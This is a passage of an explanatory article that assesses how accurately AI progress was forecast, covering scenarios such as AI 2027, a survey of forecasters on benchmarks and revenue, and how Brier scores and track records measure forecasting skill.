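| Lead over the nearest rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The SWE-bench prediction was the clearest miss, since the score had risen by only 2.5 points instead of the expected 13. OpenAI later found faulty tests in the benchmark, which might have made the predicted score impossible to reach without cheating.

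The overall grade is 58 to 66 per cent when averaged by category and 75 per cent when averaged across individual predictions. The second figure is higher because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned compute, which grew mostly on schedule. Time horizons grew at 66 per cent of the pace shown in the group's first published graph, which contained an error, and at 104 per cent of the pace in a corrected version.

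Many of the scenario's descriptions were accurate too. It described the agents of 2025 as impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice, with personal assistants struggling to find users while coding agents spread. The authors admit that some of their other predictions were easy, because they described things already true in April 2025.

Their grade may also go out of date. In a later reply to a reader on Second Thoughts, one of the graders said revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario. AI's speed-up of research was behind schedule in early 2026, but it is now about five months ahead if METR's November estimate for Anthropic is right.

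Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", is more impressive because he published it in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He predicted the popularity of chatbots, models that reason step by step, and American limits on chip exports to China. Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then listed exceptions. The export limits came in late 2022 instead of mid-2024. Kokotajlo was also too slow on a technical milestone, since AI beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in late 2022 instead of 2025, and too fast on a social effect, since the rise in AI propaganda he expected did not happen. Alexander is also a co-author of *AI 2027*, so he is not a neutral judge.

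### Whether the pattern holds

The strongest counterevidence comes from a survey in which 421 people, about half of whom expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030, forecast AI progress for the end of 2025:

| Question | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (72% soon after) | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
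| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% soon after) | 40% | 41% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These enthusiasts were too low on two of the four tests, too high on one and almost exactly right on the fourth. Their largest error about the economy was underestimating revenue by half. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that tripling the correct figure of $6.4 billion would still have given only $19.2 billion. Cotra, who came third, was too high on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, but her revenue forecast of $17 billion was almost as far below the result as the median forecast.

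Forecasters have also underestimated how much AI speeds up research. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's figures for Anthropic imply a factor of about 1.8, although Ord's lower estimate of the acceleration could bring that figure within Greenblatt's range. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that forecasts in an earlier Metaculus tournament on AI progress barely beat chance, and that the worst misses had no clear pattern.

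Whether forecasters guess too low or too high on a benchmark may depend on the score when they make the forecast. They greatly underestimated future scores on MATH, which stood at 7 per cent, and also underestimated those on Cybench and OSWorld. They overestimated scores on SWE-bench, which had already passed 70 per cent. A score near zero has a lot of room to rise unexpectedly, while faulty questions can limit further gains once a score is near the top. This explanation is based on only a few tests, but it would also account for some of the change since 2022.

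Some of AI's effects outside the laboratory may come more slowly because they depend on more than the technology. A company can earn more as soon as customers pay to use its model, but to replace radiologists or put a million driverless cars on the road, it also needs regulators, insurers and employers to change what they do. Forecasters have made the same mistake with other technologies, expecting too much too soon. In the 2022 tournament, experts expected machines to capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the real amount was 0.01 million.

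Cotra's forecasts for 2026 fit this explanation. In August she scored ten practical tasks in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). AI had already solved the hardest Olympiad problem, which she had given about an 80 per cent chance, and had arguably produced publishable mathematics, which she had given a 20 per cent chance. But it was nowhere near able to organise a wedding for 100 guests. She judged that AI was reaching milestones 30 to 50 per cent faster than she had expected, but warned that she had chosen tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

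### How much a track record can prove

The Brier rule scores a forecast as (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible score. For the Olympiad question:

| Forecaster | Probability | Score if AI reaches gold | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.955 | 0.001 |
| Experts | 8.6% | 0.835 | 0.007 |
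| Someone who always answers 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

AI did reach gold, so the constant guesser easily got the best score on this question, but would do badly over many questions. If there were 20 questions with these same probabilities and only one of the events happened, the superforecasters would average 0.048, the experts 0.049 and the constant guesser 0.25, where lower is better. So even over 20 questions, superforecasters and experts could score almost the same, although one group's probabilities are nearly four times the other's.

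The results of the tournament's four AI questions suggest that the experts understood AI better than the superforecasters did, but how strongly depends on whether the questions were independent tests. If they were, multiplying the probabilities in the earlier table shows that the experts gave the actual combination of results about 65 times the probability that superforecasters did. Someone who began undecided between the two groups would end up 98 per cent sure that the experts understood AI better. But all four results depended on language models improving quickly. If they amount to one test, the ratio is about 3 and the confidence about 74 per cent.

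People also remember correct forecasts more than wrong ones. If 100 people write scenarios and each has a 5 per cent chance of looking prophetic, about five will, and readers will hear much more about those five than about the rest. Kokotajlo made so many specific claims that luck is unlikely to explain them all, but he is also famous partly because they came true. Grading every forecast avoids this problem. The annual State of AI Report has done this for the 69 forecasts it made from 2018 to 2025, and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. But readers can't tell whether that 48 per cent hit rate is good without a probability for each forecast, because anyone can raise a hit rate by predicting safer things.

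Forecasting test scores well is weak evidence of being right about superintelligence, because a trend can predict next year's scores without showing which score, if any, amounts to superintelligence. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast about as accurately as people who expected them later. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on questions whose answers were known and beliefs about long-term risks. Individual forecasters in its tournament did no better than a simple extension of past trends, partly because many of the questions concerned things that change slowly.

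More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. On one of them, superforecasters gave a 1 per cent chance that Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, and the experts gave 9 per cent.
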